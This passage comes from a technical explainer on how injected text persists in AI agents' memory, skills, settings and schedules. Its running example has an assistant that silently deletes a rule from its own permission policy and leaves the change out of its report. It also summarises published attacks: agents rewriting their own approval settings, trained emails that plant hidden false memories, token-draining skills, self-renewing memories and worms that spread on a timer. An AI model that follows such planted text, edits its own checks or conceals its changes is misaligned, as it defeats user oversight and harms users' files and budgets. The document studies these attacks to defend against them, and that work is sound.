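| 20 | 38% |

The chance can never exceed 40%, because in the other 60% of cases the file contains nothing to obey. The assistant either saved the claim or didn't, and that outcome holds for all twenty sessions, so treating the 6% as an independent chance in each session would wrongly give 71% after twenty.

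The formula assumes that, once the item is in memory, each session's outcome is independent of the others and has the same probability. This assumption fails badly in MemoryDojo's Letta results. The model acted on the attacker's text in 15.3% of later tasks, almost the same as the invented 0.15. If those had been independent chances, about 65% of runs of the benchmark's lengths would have had at least one success, but only 16.7% did. The successes were concentrated in those runs, with roughly seven in each.

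In the extreme case, 15% of stored items would work in every session and the rest would never work. Ruth's chance of any harm would then stay at 6% however many sessions she ran, but an item that worked once would work in all twenty sessions. The average number of harmful sessions is 1.2 either way.

The probability can also rise over time if an early success leaves a precedent, as it did with Haiku, or fall if newer memories displace the item. In MemoryDojo's longer runs, the rate of harmful actions declined with distance from the attack for every system except Letta, which always keeps part of its memory in the context. A notes file that loads in full also keeps the line in the context, so Ruth can't count on it losing its effect. If she finds the line there after the third session, it was stored, so the factor of 0.4 no longer applies. With the invented numbers, the chance that it has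 already worked is 1 − 0.85³, or about 39%.

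## How a stored item changes the system without notice

Ruth never asked for the line about the release settings that the assistant saved in its notes file, and she doesn't know it is there. A change made by an agent is a silent modification if it meets three tests:

1. The harness didn't ask anyone to approve it.
2. The agent's reply doesn't mention it.
3. No record that the user normally reads shows it.

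The new line passes all three tests. Ruth's harness lets the assistant write notes without asking, the assistant's closing message mentioned only the leap-year fix, and Ruth rarely opens the notes file. If she read that file every Friday, the change would fail the third test, so whether a change is silent depends partly on the user's habits.

An approval prompt gives the user notice of a change only if it covers that change. In one of the public reports collected in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Codex's prompt displayed only the first of several chained commands, so the user approved commands they hadn't been shown. An "always allow" answer from last month doesn't give notice of a later change either. If an agent works in the background and sends no reply, the user can't learn of the change from a reply, and a complete log doesn't help if nobody opens it.

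Many silent changes are harmless. Harnesses update caches and summaries all the time, and few users would want to hear about each update. But a harmful change made silently can last for months because nobody knows to reverse it.

### The agent's own files and the user's

| What changes | What it affects later | Where the user might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and other memory items | The text the model receives in later sessions | The memory file or store |
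| Skill files | How the agent does one type of task | The skills folder |
| Settings | Which tools, hooks and outside servers the harness loads | A settings file, often in the home folder |
| Permission lists | Which calls run without a prompt | Prompts that no longer appear |
| Schedules | What the agent does when the user is away | The schedule |
| The user's files and services | The user's own work | The file, its version history or the service |

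The first five rows describe changes to the agent itself. If the assistant damages the date module, Ruth will probably see it when she reviews the edits or runs the tests. A change to the agent produces no such evidence at first, because it affects what the agent does later, possibly in a different project. Users also have less reason to look at these files, and version control doesn't cover the ones in the home folder.

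Some files belong to both groups. A project's instruction file, for example, is part of Ruth's repository, but the harness also loads it into the agent's context, so a contributor who edits it changes both the project and the agent.

### Escalation by role and by reach

In *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, Li and colleagues use their scheme of text, role and reach to describe how outside text gets into such files. Here, ρ is the role of a context source and σ is its reach.

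Suppose an attacker controls the text of source j, and the same or similar text later appears in source k. Li and colleagues distinguish two kinds of privilege escalation:

By role: ρ(j) < ρ(k)

By reach: σ(j) < σ(k)

The symbol < means "ranks below" for roles and "covers less than" for reach. When the stranger's claim moved from a tool result into Ruth's notes file, it gained a higher-ranking role and a wider reach.

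The harness worked as designed throughout. An agent copies text in the same way when it saves a correct build command from an issue to its notes, and Ruth would want it to do that. Forbidding such copying would therefore make memory much less useful.

Li and colleagues found 16 attack vectors in twelve harnesses. Seven involve where a harness looks for context, such as instruction files in the subfolders of a downloaded project, or file names and version history that it loads automatically. Two involve the tags that separate one piece of context from the next, which an outsider can imitate because they are ordinary text. The other seven involve the harness's rules for assembling context, including which of two competing files it loads.

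One demonstration used such a rule against an automated code reviewer built on Codex. A contributor's pull request included an instruction file that took precedence over the maintainers' own. The reviewer followed the new file, skipped the folder containing a serious flaw, and approved the request. Without the extra file, the reviewer reported the flaw. The maintainers' review prompt was the same both times, so nothing in it would have alerted them.

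In another demonstration, a user checked the obvious instruction files in an unfamiliar project, then ran Gemini CLI in a sandbox. A file deep in the project led the agent to save a memory that applied to all the user's projects. The sandbox didn't prevent this because the harness's memory tool could write outside it. Deleting the project would have left the memory in place.

### How often the text moves

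Li and colleagues built a tool called CORA to search for such paths systematically. A language model first reads a harness's source code and lists possible sources of context. CORA then puts a random marker in each source, launches the harness, and records what the harness sends to the model. The message containing the marker shows which role the harness gives that source. CORA determines the source's reach by launching the harness twice in one project and once in another, then checking which launches include the marker.

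CORA identified 463 sources and confirmed 282 of them. Most of the others contained text that an outsider couldn't freely choose. Of the confirmed sources, 183 enter the context in the system role, and 255 reach beyond a single session. The same kind of file can rank differently in different harnesses. For example, a project's instruction file enters as a user message in Codex and Claude Code but as a system message in six of the other harnesses.

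CORA next paired each source with every source of higher role or wider reach, which produced 1,761 candidate paths. It tested each path in two runs. In the first, the lower source contained an instruction to copy text into the higher one. CORA then removed that instruction and ran an unrelated task to check whether the copied text loaded and whether the agent acted on it.

| Harness and model | Candidate paths | Text loaded from the higher source | Agent acted on it |
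|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve, GPT-5.5 | 1,761 | 1,315 | 1,034 |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | 468 | 225 | 222 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 51 | 36 | 31 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 102 | 82 | 65 |

Li and colleagues describe all 282 sources as vulnerable, which is a little strong, because confirming a source shows only that it can carry a short text chosen by someone else. The results for the paths are more informative, but the copied instruction was harmless, such as running a "hello world" script, so the model was less likely to refuse it than a harmful one. A skilled attacker could also write better instructions than CORA's simple template. The results are good evidence that harnesses do little to stop text from moving up, but only weak evidence of how often a model would move a harmful instruction.

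Li and colleagues reported their findings to the developers of all twelve harnesses. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged the findings, and new versions of Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline include mitigations. The researchers also want each developer to publish a list of the sources its harness loads, with their roles and reach. With such a list, users like the one with the sandbox would at least know where to look.

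### When an agent can edit its own permissions

A false note has to influence the model again in each session, and the harness still checks the resulting calls. A change to the permission settings removes some of those checks, so they are also missing when a new injection or a mistake leads to a harmful call later.

Let A(P) be the set of calls that the settings P allow, as in the discussion of Progent. Suppose one of those calls is an edit that replaces P with looser settings P′. The agent can make that edit and then use the new settings, so its authority includes at least

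A(P) ∪ A(P′)

If P′ allows everything, then P also allowed everything, with one extra step. This is true even if the rest of P is a long and careful list of prohibitions.

Li and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 harnesses could change their own settings files when running in a mode that approves actions automatically. Claude Code and Aider still asked the user. Claude Code lacked this protection in the *Ring-0 by Default* experiments, so the protection may depend on the version or on how the agent makes the edit.

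In a demonstration with Cline, this happened even though the model recognised the attack. The user had switched off command execution and asked the agent to quote any injection it found in an issue instead of following it. The model quoted the injection, but Cline reads tool calls from the model's ordinary text, and it parsed part of the quotation as calls to write two files. One of them changed Cline's settings so that commands would run without approval.

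The best-known case of this kind is CVE-2025-53773, a vulnerability in GitHub Copilot that Microsoft has since fixed. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, a post on a security research blog, describes how Copilot's agent mode in the editor VS Code could write files in the open project, saving them straight to disk without the user's review or approval. One of these files held the project's editor settings, and a setting in it could turn off all of Copilot's confirmation prompts. The setting was experimental, but every copy of the editor included it.

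An injection in a source file or web page could therefore get Copilot to change the setting and then run commands on the developer's machine. Copilot changed the setting without asking the developer because the change was only a file edit, and the new setting let it run commands without asking. A rule requiring approval for every command would have given no protection once the setting had changed.

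The blog's author reported the flaw on 29 June 2025, and two other researchers found it independently. Microsoft released a fix in August. According to the security company Wiz, the fix requires the user to approve configuration changes that affect security settings. STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2025) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw "Important", with a severity score of 7.8 out of 10 and no known exploitation.

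An agent's settings may need protection from other agents as well as from the agent itself. Embrace The Red warned that developers often run several agents in the same project, where one can rewrite another's configuration. Li and colleagues later demonstrated this with Claude Code and Aider. An injected formatting rule led Claude Code to add a comment to a source file. Aider, which was watching the project for comments addressed to it, acted on the comment and changed Claude Code's permissions.

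An attacker can also alter an agent before it reaches the user. In July 2025, an outsider got code into the public repository for Amazon Q's VS Code extension, and Amazon shipped it in an official release. The code contained a prompt instructing an agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon released a clean version and said that an error had kept the code from running and that no customer resources were affected. Users who had installed the update were not notified of the new instructions, and few would have read the extension's code.

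### A false memory from a single email

In the attacks on permissions, the lack of notice is mostly a side effect of how the product works. In MemGhost, an attack described in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), keeping the user unaware is part of the attacker's goal. The attacker sends one email meant to make a personal agent save a false memory, leave it out of its reply, and use it in a later session. The attacker can't query the victim's agent or try again.

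Instead, the attacker practises on an imitation. Zhang and colleagues built a simplified agent with email and file tools and trained a language model to write emails that worked on it. The training reward was, in slightly simplified form,

R = R(write) × (R(hide) + λ)

R(write) measures how well the agent saved the false memory, and R(hide) measures how well its visible reply hid that it had done so. The small constant λ keeps some reward for emails that plant the memory but don't yet hide it. A memory in a file that always loads normally received five times the reward of one in a store that the agent has to search.

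The researchers put each attack email in an inbox with ordinary messages. The agent processed the inbox either at the user's request (foreground) or on a schedule. They also repeated the foreground test, this time also asking the agent to list what it had checked and done. The table gives the results for 56 test cases.

| Agent and type of run | Memory saved | Reply hid it | Later answer affected | All three |
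|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, background | 96.4% | 100% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, foreground | 94.6% | 82.1% | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, asked to list actions | 67.9% | 7.1% | 48.2% | 1.8% |
| Claude Code SDK with Sonnet 4.6, background | 73.2% | 73.2% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Claude Code SDK with Sonnet 4.6, foreground | 51.8% | 51.8% | 48.2% | 48.2% |
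| Claude Code SDK with Sonnet 4.6, asked to list actions | 33.9% | 23.2% | 33.9% | 23.2% |

Background runs are the worst case partly because the harness may not show the user any reply unless something meets a condition the user has set. In foreground runs, concealment also depended on how much the model wrote. MiniMax-M2.5 saved the false memory in 98.2% of cases but concealed it in only 21.4%, because it tended to include its reasoning in the reply. Replies without this reasoning, which most users would prefer, made the change harder to notice.

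In the background results, Sonnet resisted the email by not saving the memory in 15 of the 56 cases. Encouragingly, the figures imply that its reply revealed the attempt to the user in at least 14 of those 15.

Asking the agent to list its actions is a simple precaution, and with GPT-5.4 it nearly eliminated complete attack successes. It didn't prevent the writes, though, and the user would still have to notice the entry and delete it. Sonnet omitted 13 of the 19 false memories it saved from its list. The harness has a record of which files the agent wrote and could print that list itself, which would be more reliable than asking a model that has just followed an attacker's email.

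Existing defences did poorly. DataSentinel, which scans incoming text for injections, missed 91.6% of the emails. AgentDoG, which reviews the full record of a run, missed 93.5% of the attacks on OpenClaw and 40.4% of those on the Claude Code SDK. Handwritten emails that asked the agent to quietly save something never succeeded against GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6, so the danger comes from the training, not from the request alone.

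Zhang and colleagues chose their cases in a way that raises these rates. They wrote 200 cases, placed each false memory directly into OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and kept only the 108 that changed the agent's later answer. If the other 92 would also have failed when planted by email, the 87.5% rate would fall to about 47% across all 200 cases. That is still high for an attack in which the attacker needs to know only the victim's email address and that an agent reads the inbox.

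### Damage to files, mostly without an attacker

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines what agents do to their users' files, using 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, about 13 harnesses. It classes 158 as incidents with confirmed harm and 49 as exploits, meaning demonstrated attack paths. The rest describe weaknesses with no demonstrated effect.

Of the 207 incidents and exploits, 44% involved writes (such as overwriting source code with placeholder text), 39% deletions, and 17% leaks of secrets. In 42% of cases, the harm reached outside the project, to system files, personal files or credentials. Some of it also affected the agent's own configuration. One agent installing an MCP server corrupted the file that listed all such servers, then deleted it and the access tokens inside.

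These percentages combine incidents and exploits, so they don't show how much of the damage involved an attacker. By the study's count of causes, most of the reported harm evidently needed no attacker. Prompt injection was a cause in 21 of the 290 reports, about 7%, including the one on CVE-2025-53773. In 130 reports, the model chose a wrong action, such as deleting files that the user had asked it to archive.

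In the same study, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of the cases where its reaction was known, and gave a false account in another 11%. Where users' awareness was known, they still noticed the harm at once in 83% of cases, noticed later in 10%, and never noticed in 8%. Security researchers reported the cases that users never noticed, which typically involved stolen credentials.

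The 83% offers little reassurance, because people can only report damage they have found. A collection of public reports will therefore contain few silent modifications, however common they are. Missing files are also easier to notice than an extra line in a permission list. The study is good evidence about the kinds of visible damage agents cause, but it can't be used to estimate how much damage goes unnoticed.

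### Checking what changed as well as what was approved

Most of the checks described so far examine an action before it runs. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing the lasting result with what someone approved. In the paper's main example, an application approves changing the status of invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". The agent issues the right command and the database reports success. But a trigger in the database, a rule that runs automatically after certain changes, also adds a notification that nobody approved.

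Their system, EffectMatch, represents the approved changes as a collection A and the changes that actually occurred as a collection E. Here

E = A + {a new notification}

There are three possible verdicts:

- **Exact:** the record of changes is complete, and E = A.
- **Diverged:** the record is complete, and E ≠ A.
- **Indeterminate:** the system can't establish that the record is complete.

Where the database allows it, EffectMatch runs the command in an uncommitted transaction, compares E with A, and in this example cancels both changes. It also saves the verdict so a later process doesn't act on the command's apparent success. If a payment request goes out and the reply gets lost, the verdict is indeterminate and the workflow stops instead of paying twice.

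The application or the user specifies A beforehand, and E comes from the database's records, so the agent supplies neither side of the comparison. The main advantage over asking the agent to list its actions is that an agent misled by an injection can't leave a change out.

On 206 public business tasks, EffectMatch let every correct run through and blocked every incorrect result. In a separate test on twelve tasks whose approved results the researchers had worked out independently, it caught all 39 combinations of task and introduced fault. The developers ran these tests themselves, on databases and business services where they could list every way of making a lasting change. EffectMatch refuses to run an operation if it finds a route to such a change that it can neither observe nor block, and an unrestricted shell would offer many such routes.

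What the comparison catches also depends on what it measures. In the invoice example, EffectMatch counts the writes to each table, so it would accept a wrong value written to the right table. It can also compare exact values, but someone has to know them in advance. That works less well for memory than for an invoice, because nobody can specify beforehand which useful facts an agent will learn from an inbox. If the approved result allows one new memory, a false memory from MemGhost would pass.

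Settings are easier to protect this way because most tasks shouldn't change an agent's permissions, so the approved result can require the files that set them to stay the same. *Beyond Approved Actions* doesn't test this use.

### The assistant removes one rule

A week later, Ruth asks the assistant to fix a rounding error in the date module. The harness loads the notes file. The assistant fixes the error, then follows the stranger's line and tries to edit the release settings. The first rule in Ruth's policy denies the edit, and the error message includes a suggestion to try another approach.

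Ruth keeps the policy in a file inside the repository. The assistant opens the file and deletes the rule that blocked its edit. The policy engine permits this because another rule allows edits to any file in the repository, and Ruth never wrote an exception for the policy file. The stranger's comment didn't mention the policy. The assistant found this step on its own while trying to satisfy what looked like a project requirement.

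The change meets all three tests. Ruth gets no prompt, and the assistant's closing message describes only the rounding error. She has excluded the policy file from version control because it contains her personal settings, so it doesn't appear in the list of edits she reviews. A comparison of results would have revealed the change if it had covered that file, since her request gave no reason for the policy to change.

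Her engine reads the policy only at launch, so the release settings are still intact when the session ends. The next time she starts the assistant, the engine will allow it to edit those settings, and the note with the instruction to edit them will load again.

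## How a stored item can set off actions without end

The stranger's line in Ruth's notes file still depends on Ruth. The assistant reads it only when she starts a session, and once the release settings match the line, there is nothing left to change. A stored item can cause endless activity only if something other than the user keeps starting the work, or if a single session never reaches a stopping point. There are four ways this can happen:

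| Kind of repetition | How a stored item could start it | What normally ends it |
|---|---|---|
| A loop within one session | It sets a goal that the agent can never meet, or adds steps to every task | The model writes a closing message, or the harness reaches a step limit |
| Sub-agents that start sub-agents | It tells each agent to delegate, and every sub-agent receives the same item | The subtasks are complete, or the harness limits the depth |
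| A schedule or start-up file | It enters a task list that a timer loads, or leads the agent to create a timer | Someone deletes the entry, or it expires |
| Messages to other agents | It tells the agent to pass the text on, and the recipients store it too | A recipient doesn't reply or pass it on |

*SoK* (Mishra, Niroula et al., 2026) describes agents that search documents over several steps until the model ends the search or the agent reaches a fixed maximum number of steps. Stored text can influence when the model stops, so only the fixed maximum applies regardless of what the agent has read.

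Delegation and restarts can weaken even that limit. *Quine* (2026) describes a design in which agents run as ordinary operating-system processes. A child agent inherits its parent's context history, so an injected item in that history would reach the child too. An agent can also save its progress and replace itself with a fresh copy that continues the task with a clean context. If a harness counts steps separately for each context, the copy's count starts from zero.

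A schedule keeps running without the model deciding to continue it. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues) describes two kinds of timer in OpenClaw. A heartbeat starts a background turn every 30 minutes by default, and the agent follows a checklist in a file that it can edit. A cron job starts a task at times that the user or the agent has set.

### The arithmetic of runs that start runs

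Let r be the average number of further runs that each run triggers, by any of these routes. One run leads to r others on average, those lead to r² more, and so on. If r stays the same throughout, the expected total, including the original run, is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r), for r below 1

| r | Expected total |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 runs |
| 0.9 | 10 runs |
| 0.99 | 100 runs |
| 1 or more | No finite value |

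When r is close to 1, a small change in r greatly changes the expected amount of work, so a rough estimate of r is little help in predicting it. Some chains will also be much longer than average. If each run triggers one more with probability 0.9 and otherwise none, about 12% of chains go beyond 20 runs.

When r is 1 and the number of further runs varies by chance, every chain eventually ends, but some last so long that the average length is infinite. When r is above 1, some chains may never end. A working schedule always triggers another run, so its chain never ends by chance.

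Limits on depth make the total finite but not necessarily small. If every agent starts three sub-agents, down to a depth of five, the total is

1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 agents

If each run is capped at 25 steps, 364 runs can take 9,100 steps in total. The cap also doesn't stop a scheduled job from starting new runs. A job that restarts every half hour runs 48 times a day, so it can take 25 × 48 = 1,200 steps a day, or 438,000 a year, without any run exceeding the cap.

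### Draining tokens by prolonging tool use

An attacker can also make each run more expensive. Early attacks targeted a single model response, for instance by getting the model to write far more than it needed to. *Clawdrain* (Dong and Lu, 2026) summarises several, including OverThink, which plants difficult decoy problems in retrieved text so that the model uses tokens reasoning about them. Later attacks, such as Beyond Max Tokens, used a malicious tool to draw the agent into a long series of calls that still ended in a correct answer.

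Clawdrain uses a skill file in OpenClaw to set off repeated actions. According to the file, a data provider requires verification in several stages. At each stage, the agent has to submit a long sequence of numbers to a script that comes with the skill. The script rejects shortened sequences and makes the agent try again, and it releases the requested data only after the last stage. To the user, this looks like a slow but successful request.

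The table compares an ordinary request with the same kind of request at the attack's heaviest setting, which had five stages.

| Model | Input tokens, ordinary | Input tokens, attacked | Increase | Cost per request | Correct answer under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13,337 | 218,697 | 16.4 times | $0.02 to $0.29 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60,593 | 310,394 | 5.1 times | $0.19 to $1.01 | No |
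| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54,011 | 154,844 | 2.9 times | $0.008 to $0.023 | Yes |

Most of the cost didn't come from writing out the numbers. Gemini produced only 1,273 output tokens in its heaviest run, and DeepSeek soon wrote a script to generate the sequences. The agents paid mainly for reading their own context again. If a context starts with c tokens and each round adds g more, the total input over n rounds is

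n × c + g × n(n − 1)/2

With c = 10,000 and g = 1,000, ten rounds use 145,000 tokens and twenty use 390,000, about 2.7 times as many.

The dollar figures are upper bounds because Dong and Lu used list prices, and providers often charge less for text they have recently processed, which made up about 90% of Gemini's input. The attack multiplies the cost of a session, but the session still ends because the script releases the data after the last stage.

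A schedule could cause the repetition, but Dong and Lu switched scheduled triggers off to avoid running up bills. At their prices, running the attacked Claude request every half hour would have cost about $49 a day, compared with $9 for the ordinary request. The user might not notice until the bill arrived, because a scheduled run may show nothing on screen.

### Items that get themselves stored again

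A memory item loses its effect if newer text displaces it. *Zombie Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents attacks that avoid this. In each attack, an agent reads the attacker's web page during an ordinary task, and its memory system stores part of the page. The attacker can't access the memory directly.

The tests covered two kinds of memory. The first was a sliding window, which keeps only the most recent text. The stored instruction was to revisit the attacker's page before acting, so a new copy entered the window before the old one dropped out. The second was a searchable store, where the attacker surrounded the instruction with sentences on many subjects so that searches on unrelated topics would also find it.

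After the agents visited the page, the researchers gave them 20 rounds of unrelated tasks. The instruction was present in the sliding window in every round, while ordinary injections disappeared once the window filled. The searchable store ended up with about 240 copies of the instruction, compared with about 100 for ordinary injections. When a search returned 50 items, about 23 were malicious.

The sliding-window result is clear evidence of renewal, but the copies in the searchable store are weaker evidence. The agents went through 300 rounds of tasks designed to lead them to the attacker's page, so 240 copies is less than one per round. Repeated exposure could explain that number without any copy producing another.

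Renewal in the sliding window also depends on the attacker's page staying available. If the harness blocked the page's address, the agent could not fetch new copies, and the existing copy should eventually drop out of the window.

The attack's success depended heavily on how the memory system rewrote text. When the system kept the raw history, the agent carried out the attacker's command in about 77% of later rounds. The rate was about 12% when the system stored the model's reflections on each session, and between 3% and 15% when it stored refined lessons. Yang, He and colleagues say this reduction isn't a valid defence, but it would greatly reduce the number of harmful actions, even though it wouldn't prevent all of them. Adding warnings to the prompt helped much less and left the success rate above 60%.

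The experiment tested only two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash, and ran for 20 rounds, which is too few to show that an item will last indefinitely. The researchers supplied the task for every round. A renewed item can set off actions each time the user gives the agent a task, but it doesn't start new runs by itself.

### A stored item that spreads on a timer

Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, removed the user from the cycle. They tested three open-source agent frameworks, which they don't name because the developers were still fixing the problems. Each agent had a workspace with files it could edit, a timer that regularly loaded some of those files, and access to a shared message channel.

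The attack starts with one message in the channel. An agent reads it and writes its instruction, perhaps reworded, into a task file. At the next heartbeat, the harness loads that file and the agent posts a message containing the same instruction. Another agent reads that message and does the same. Zha and Wang optimised the wording so that the instruction would still work after agents summarised or paraphrased it.

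Chains of three infected agents formed in each framework, and another chain crossed between frameworks. Nobody had to do anything after the original message. An infected agent with few permissions could pass instructions to one that could run shell commands, and the second agent carried them out with its own permissions.

The spread depends on the agents' permissions. In one framework, Zha and Wang switched file writing and messaging on and off:

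| Permissions | Instruction persists | Instruction spreads |
|---|---|---|
| File writing and messaging | Yes | Yes |
| File writing only | Yes | No |
| Messaging only | No | Yes |
| Neither | No | No |

Blocking one permission therefore stops only part of the cycle. An agent that can write files stays infected even if it can't send messages, and an agent that can only send messages can still pass the instruction on immediately.

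The heartbeat interval largely determines how fast the attack spreads. With OpenClaw's default of 30 minutes, an infected agent would post within half an hour, so a chain of three agents could form within about an hour if the others read their messages promptly. Zha and Wang write that short intervals could let an attack reach every connected agent within minutes, but they report the number of agents in each chain, not how long the chain took to form.

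Three agents in a row are also too few to estimate r. A message in a busy channel could infect several agents at once, which would put r above 1 at first, but r would fall as fewer uninfected agents remained. Even after every agent that the messages reach is infected, the number of actions can keep growing, because the timer keeps starting new turns. If ten infected agents each posted at every half-hourly heartbeat, they would send 480 messages a day.

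Both models in the study, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, followed the instructions 100% of the time, but Zha and Wang don't say how many trials they ran. Neither model is among the strongest now. The experiments show that the full cycle can work in real frameworks, but not how often it would succeed against a current model.

### Loops in a live deployment

For two weeks in February 2026, Shapira and colleagues ran OpenClaw agents that had email accounts, shell access and a shared Discord server. Twenty researchers tried to make the agents misbehave. In one series of tests, someone other than the owner tried four ways to get two agents, Ash and Flux, to loop. Both ran on the model Kimi K2.5.

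| Request | What happened |
|---|---|
| Keep checking for changed files until nothing changes | Ash stopped after about three minutes |
| Monitor a file, and write the time of each check into the same file | Ash started two background scripts with no end condition |
| Compare notes with another agent | Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself, and ended the exchange after about six minutes |
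| Reply to each of the other agent's messages with a further question | The agents kept talking, and Flux set up a job to check for new messages indefinitely |

Sources disagree on how long the last conversation lasted. The February 2026 text of *Agents of Chaos* reports that it had run for at least nine days, used about 60,000 tokens, and was still going. The project's web page reports that it lasted about one hour, after which the agents stopped their own relay jobs. The shorter figure seems more reliable because the page links to the raw logs.

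Even the longer version would have cost little, since 60,000 tokens is about what one ordinary Claude request used in Dong and Lu's tests, at a cost of 19 cents. The count may leave out context that the agents read repeatedly, in which case the real cost was higher. The background scripts were probably more serious. Ash had turned a request to watch one file into two permanent processes and reported that the setup was complete. When the researcher asked about doing the same for ten files, Ash correctly described the waste but left the existing scripts running.

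The agents also looped without an adversary. When an owner told one to check its email and respond where appropriate, it kept answering emails it had already answered, because the owner hadn't specified when an email counted as handled. Restricting it to unread emails fixed this.

Another test used up storage. A researcher asked two agents to remember all their conversations with her, and each created a file that grew with every exchange. She then sent more than ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each, and the mail server stopped working after the tenth. The attachments seem to have caused the failure, since the memory files contained only text. Neither agent told its owner about the growing load.

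These tests were designed to find failures, not to measure how common they are. Outside these tests, the agents rarely used heartbeats or cron jobs to continue working on their own, and usually asked a person for instructions. Cron jobs often failed until an OpenClaw update on 10 February, two days after the relay test, so the tests may understate the effect of a reliable timer.

### From a poisoned item to unbounded action

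Shapira and colleagues started their loops with live requests, and Dong and Lu installed their skill directly. Neither study followed an item from an outside source through memory to an endless process. The table separates what the experiments showed from inferences that combine their results.

| Link | Shown in an experiment | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Stored item to a later unauthorised action | Over 20 rounds, by Yang, He and colleagues | That it continues indefinitely |
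| Stored item to a scheduled turn, then to another agent's memory | End to end for chains of three agents, by Zha and Wang | That the spread continues through a large network |
| Request to a process or timer with no end condition | After live requests, by Shapira and colleagues | That a memory item would have the same effect |
| Skill file to a longer, more expensive session | For an installed skill, by Dong and Lu | That an injection could plant the skill, or a timer repeat the cost |
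| Stored item to sub-agents that keep starting sub-agents | Not in any of these studies | The whole link |

None of these experiments shows a poisoned memory item causing endless activity, but it takes little inference to see how a schedule could allow it. Zha and Wang's agents wrote the attacker's instruction into a file that a timer loads, and the timer doesn't stop after three agents. It would keep loading the file unless someone removed the instruction, the agent overwrote it, or the harness blocked it from loading. It is less certain that the model would follow the instruction every time.

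The case that a stored item could set off endless actions through sub-agents is much weaker. Each sub-agent would have to receive the item, follow it and have permission to start others, and a simple depth limit would end the process.

Shapira and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Zhang and others in which prompt injection caused endless action loops within a session, with a success rate above 80%. An item loaded from memory could plausibly do the same, but a step limit would end that session.

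### Stop commands that don't stop the work

A user who notices runaway activity will probably press stop. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested whether stop controls work in six frameworks for building agents: LangGraph and its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI's Agents SDK and CrewAI. Most of the tests used fixed programs without a model, so the results reflect the frameworks. In each test, Khan recorded whether an action took effect after the framework reported the run as paused, cancelled or out of time.

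In all five Python frameworks, a tool running in a separate thread could finish its action after the program had reported the cancellation. In the JavaScript version of LangGraph, this happened even with tools that didn't use a separate thread. Timeouts varied more: CrewAI reported a timeout only after the late action had finished, while OpenAI's kit didn't allow a time limit on a tool it couldn't interrupt. That restriction is inconvenient for developers, but it keeps them from relying on a time limit that the kit can't enforce.

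Approval pauses had a more serious gap. In every framework that asks before acting, when a model requested several actions at once and one needed approval, another action in the batch went ahead during the pause. Rejecting the paused action afterwards couldn't undo the one that had already run.

Khan then had four models plan tasks on LangGraph and found such an action in 215 of 1,200 runs. The rate was 44% with GPT-4o, 19% with Llama 3.3 70B, 9% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and zero with a DeepSeek model. The difference came entirely from how often each model requested the actions together. Whenever a model did, the action went ahead. Khan had chosen three tasks likely to produce such requests, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use. On an independent set of customer-service tasks, the models mostly made consequential changes one at a time.

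Khan also found 13 public reports of related failures, two of them about cancellation. In one, a LlamaIndex handler ran to completion after its run had been cancelled or had timed out.

According to Khan, the damage in cancellation and timeout cases is one action that was already in progress, so the failure is limited. But if that action creates a timer or starts a background script, its effects can outlast the session. Khan didn't test this case.

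Stopping the right process can also be difficult. Li and colleagues, who compared agents with operating systems, found that a task's identifier can refer to a wrapper around a process instead of the process itself. The harness may then report that it has stopped the task while the process keeps running.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes what a stop should guarantee. Once the harness accepts a stop request, it must start no new tool calls or model requests, and it must stop any sub-agents. It must also close pending approval requests, because a user who clicks "Allow" on an old prompt could otherwise restart part of a task they had just stopped. Background work may continue only if the harness reports it to the model. When the paper's harness was tested, one stop test failed once in ten grouped runs, and the developers couldn't find the cause.

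Khan proposes a separate program that must approve every action before it takes effect. It holds actions during a pause and refuses those that arrive after a cancellation. With this program in place, no action went ahead during a pause in any of the 1,200 model-driven runs. The result holds only if every action goes through the program, and a background script that acts directly on the machine would bypass it. Stopping one session also doesn't necessarily cancel a timer, so the next heartbeat could restart the work.

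### One budget for all the work

The arithmetic shows why a limit on each run isn't enough. To bound the total, every run that descends from the same request has to use the same budget B:

s(1) + s(2) + … + s(n) ≤ B

Here s(i) is the number of steps run i uses, and n is the total number of runs, including sub-agents, scheduled restarts and later sessions that continue the task. The harness could give Ruth's request an identifier and attach it to every sub-agent and timer that results from it. It would check the shared total before each model query or tool call. With B = 500 steps, the 364 agents in the earlier example could take at most 500 steps in total, instead of 9,100.

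As with any other firm limit, the counting has to happen outside the model, because an injected item could contain a false statement that the count has restarted. The counter also has to be stored where the agent can't change it, unlike Ruth's policy file.

The number of steps is a poor measure of token use, because a step late in a long session can use far more tokens than an early one. In one of Dong and Lu's Gemini runs, the attack used almost nine times as many tokens as normal while adding only nine model calls, so a limit of 25 steps might well not have stopped it. A limit on tokens or spending would stop this kind of attack, but not a shell script that loops without calling a model. To stop that, the operating system has to limit processes and running time.

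A shared budget also gives an attacker a new target, because an item that wastes all of it would leave nothing for Ruth's own requests. She could reduce this risk by splitting a fixed total into separate amounts for scheduled work and for tasks she starts herself.

It is harder to limit the work triggered by messages to other people's agents. Ruth's harness can count what her own agents spend, but it can't count what another owner's agent spends against her budget or rely on an identifier that arrives in a message. So each owner needs a separate limit on how much work incoming messages can trigger.

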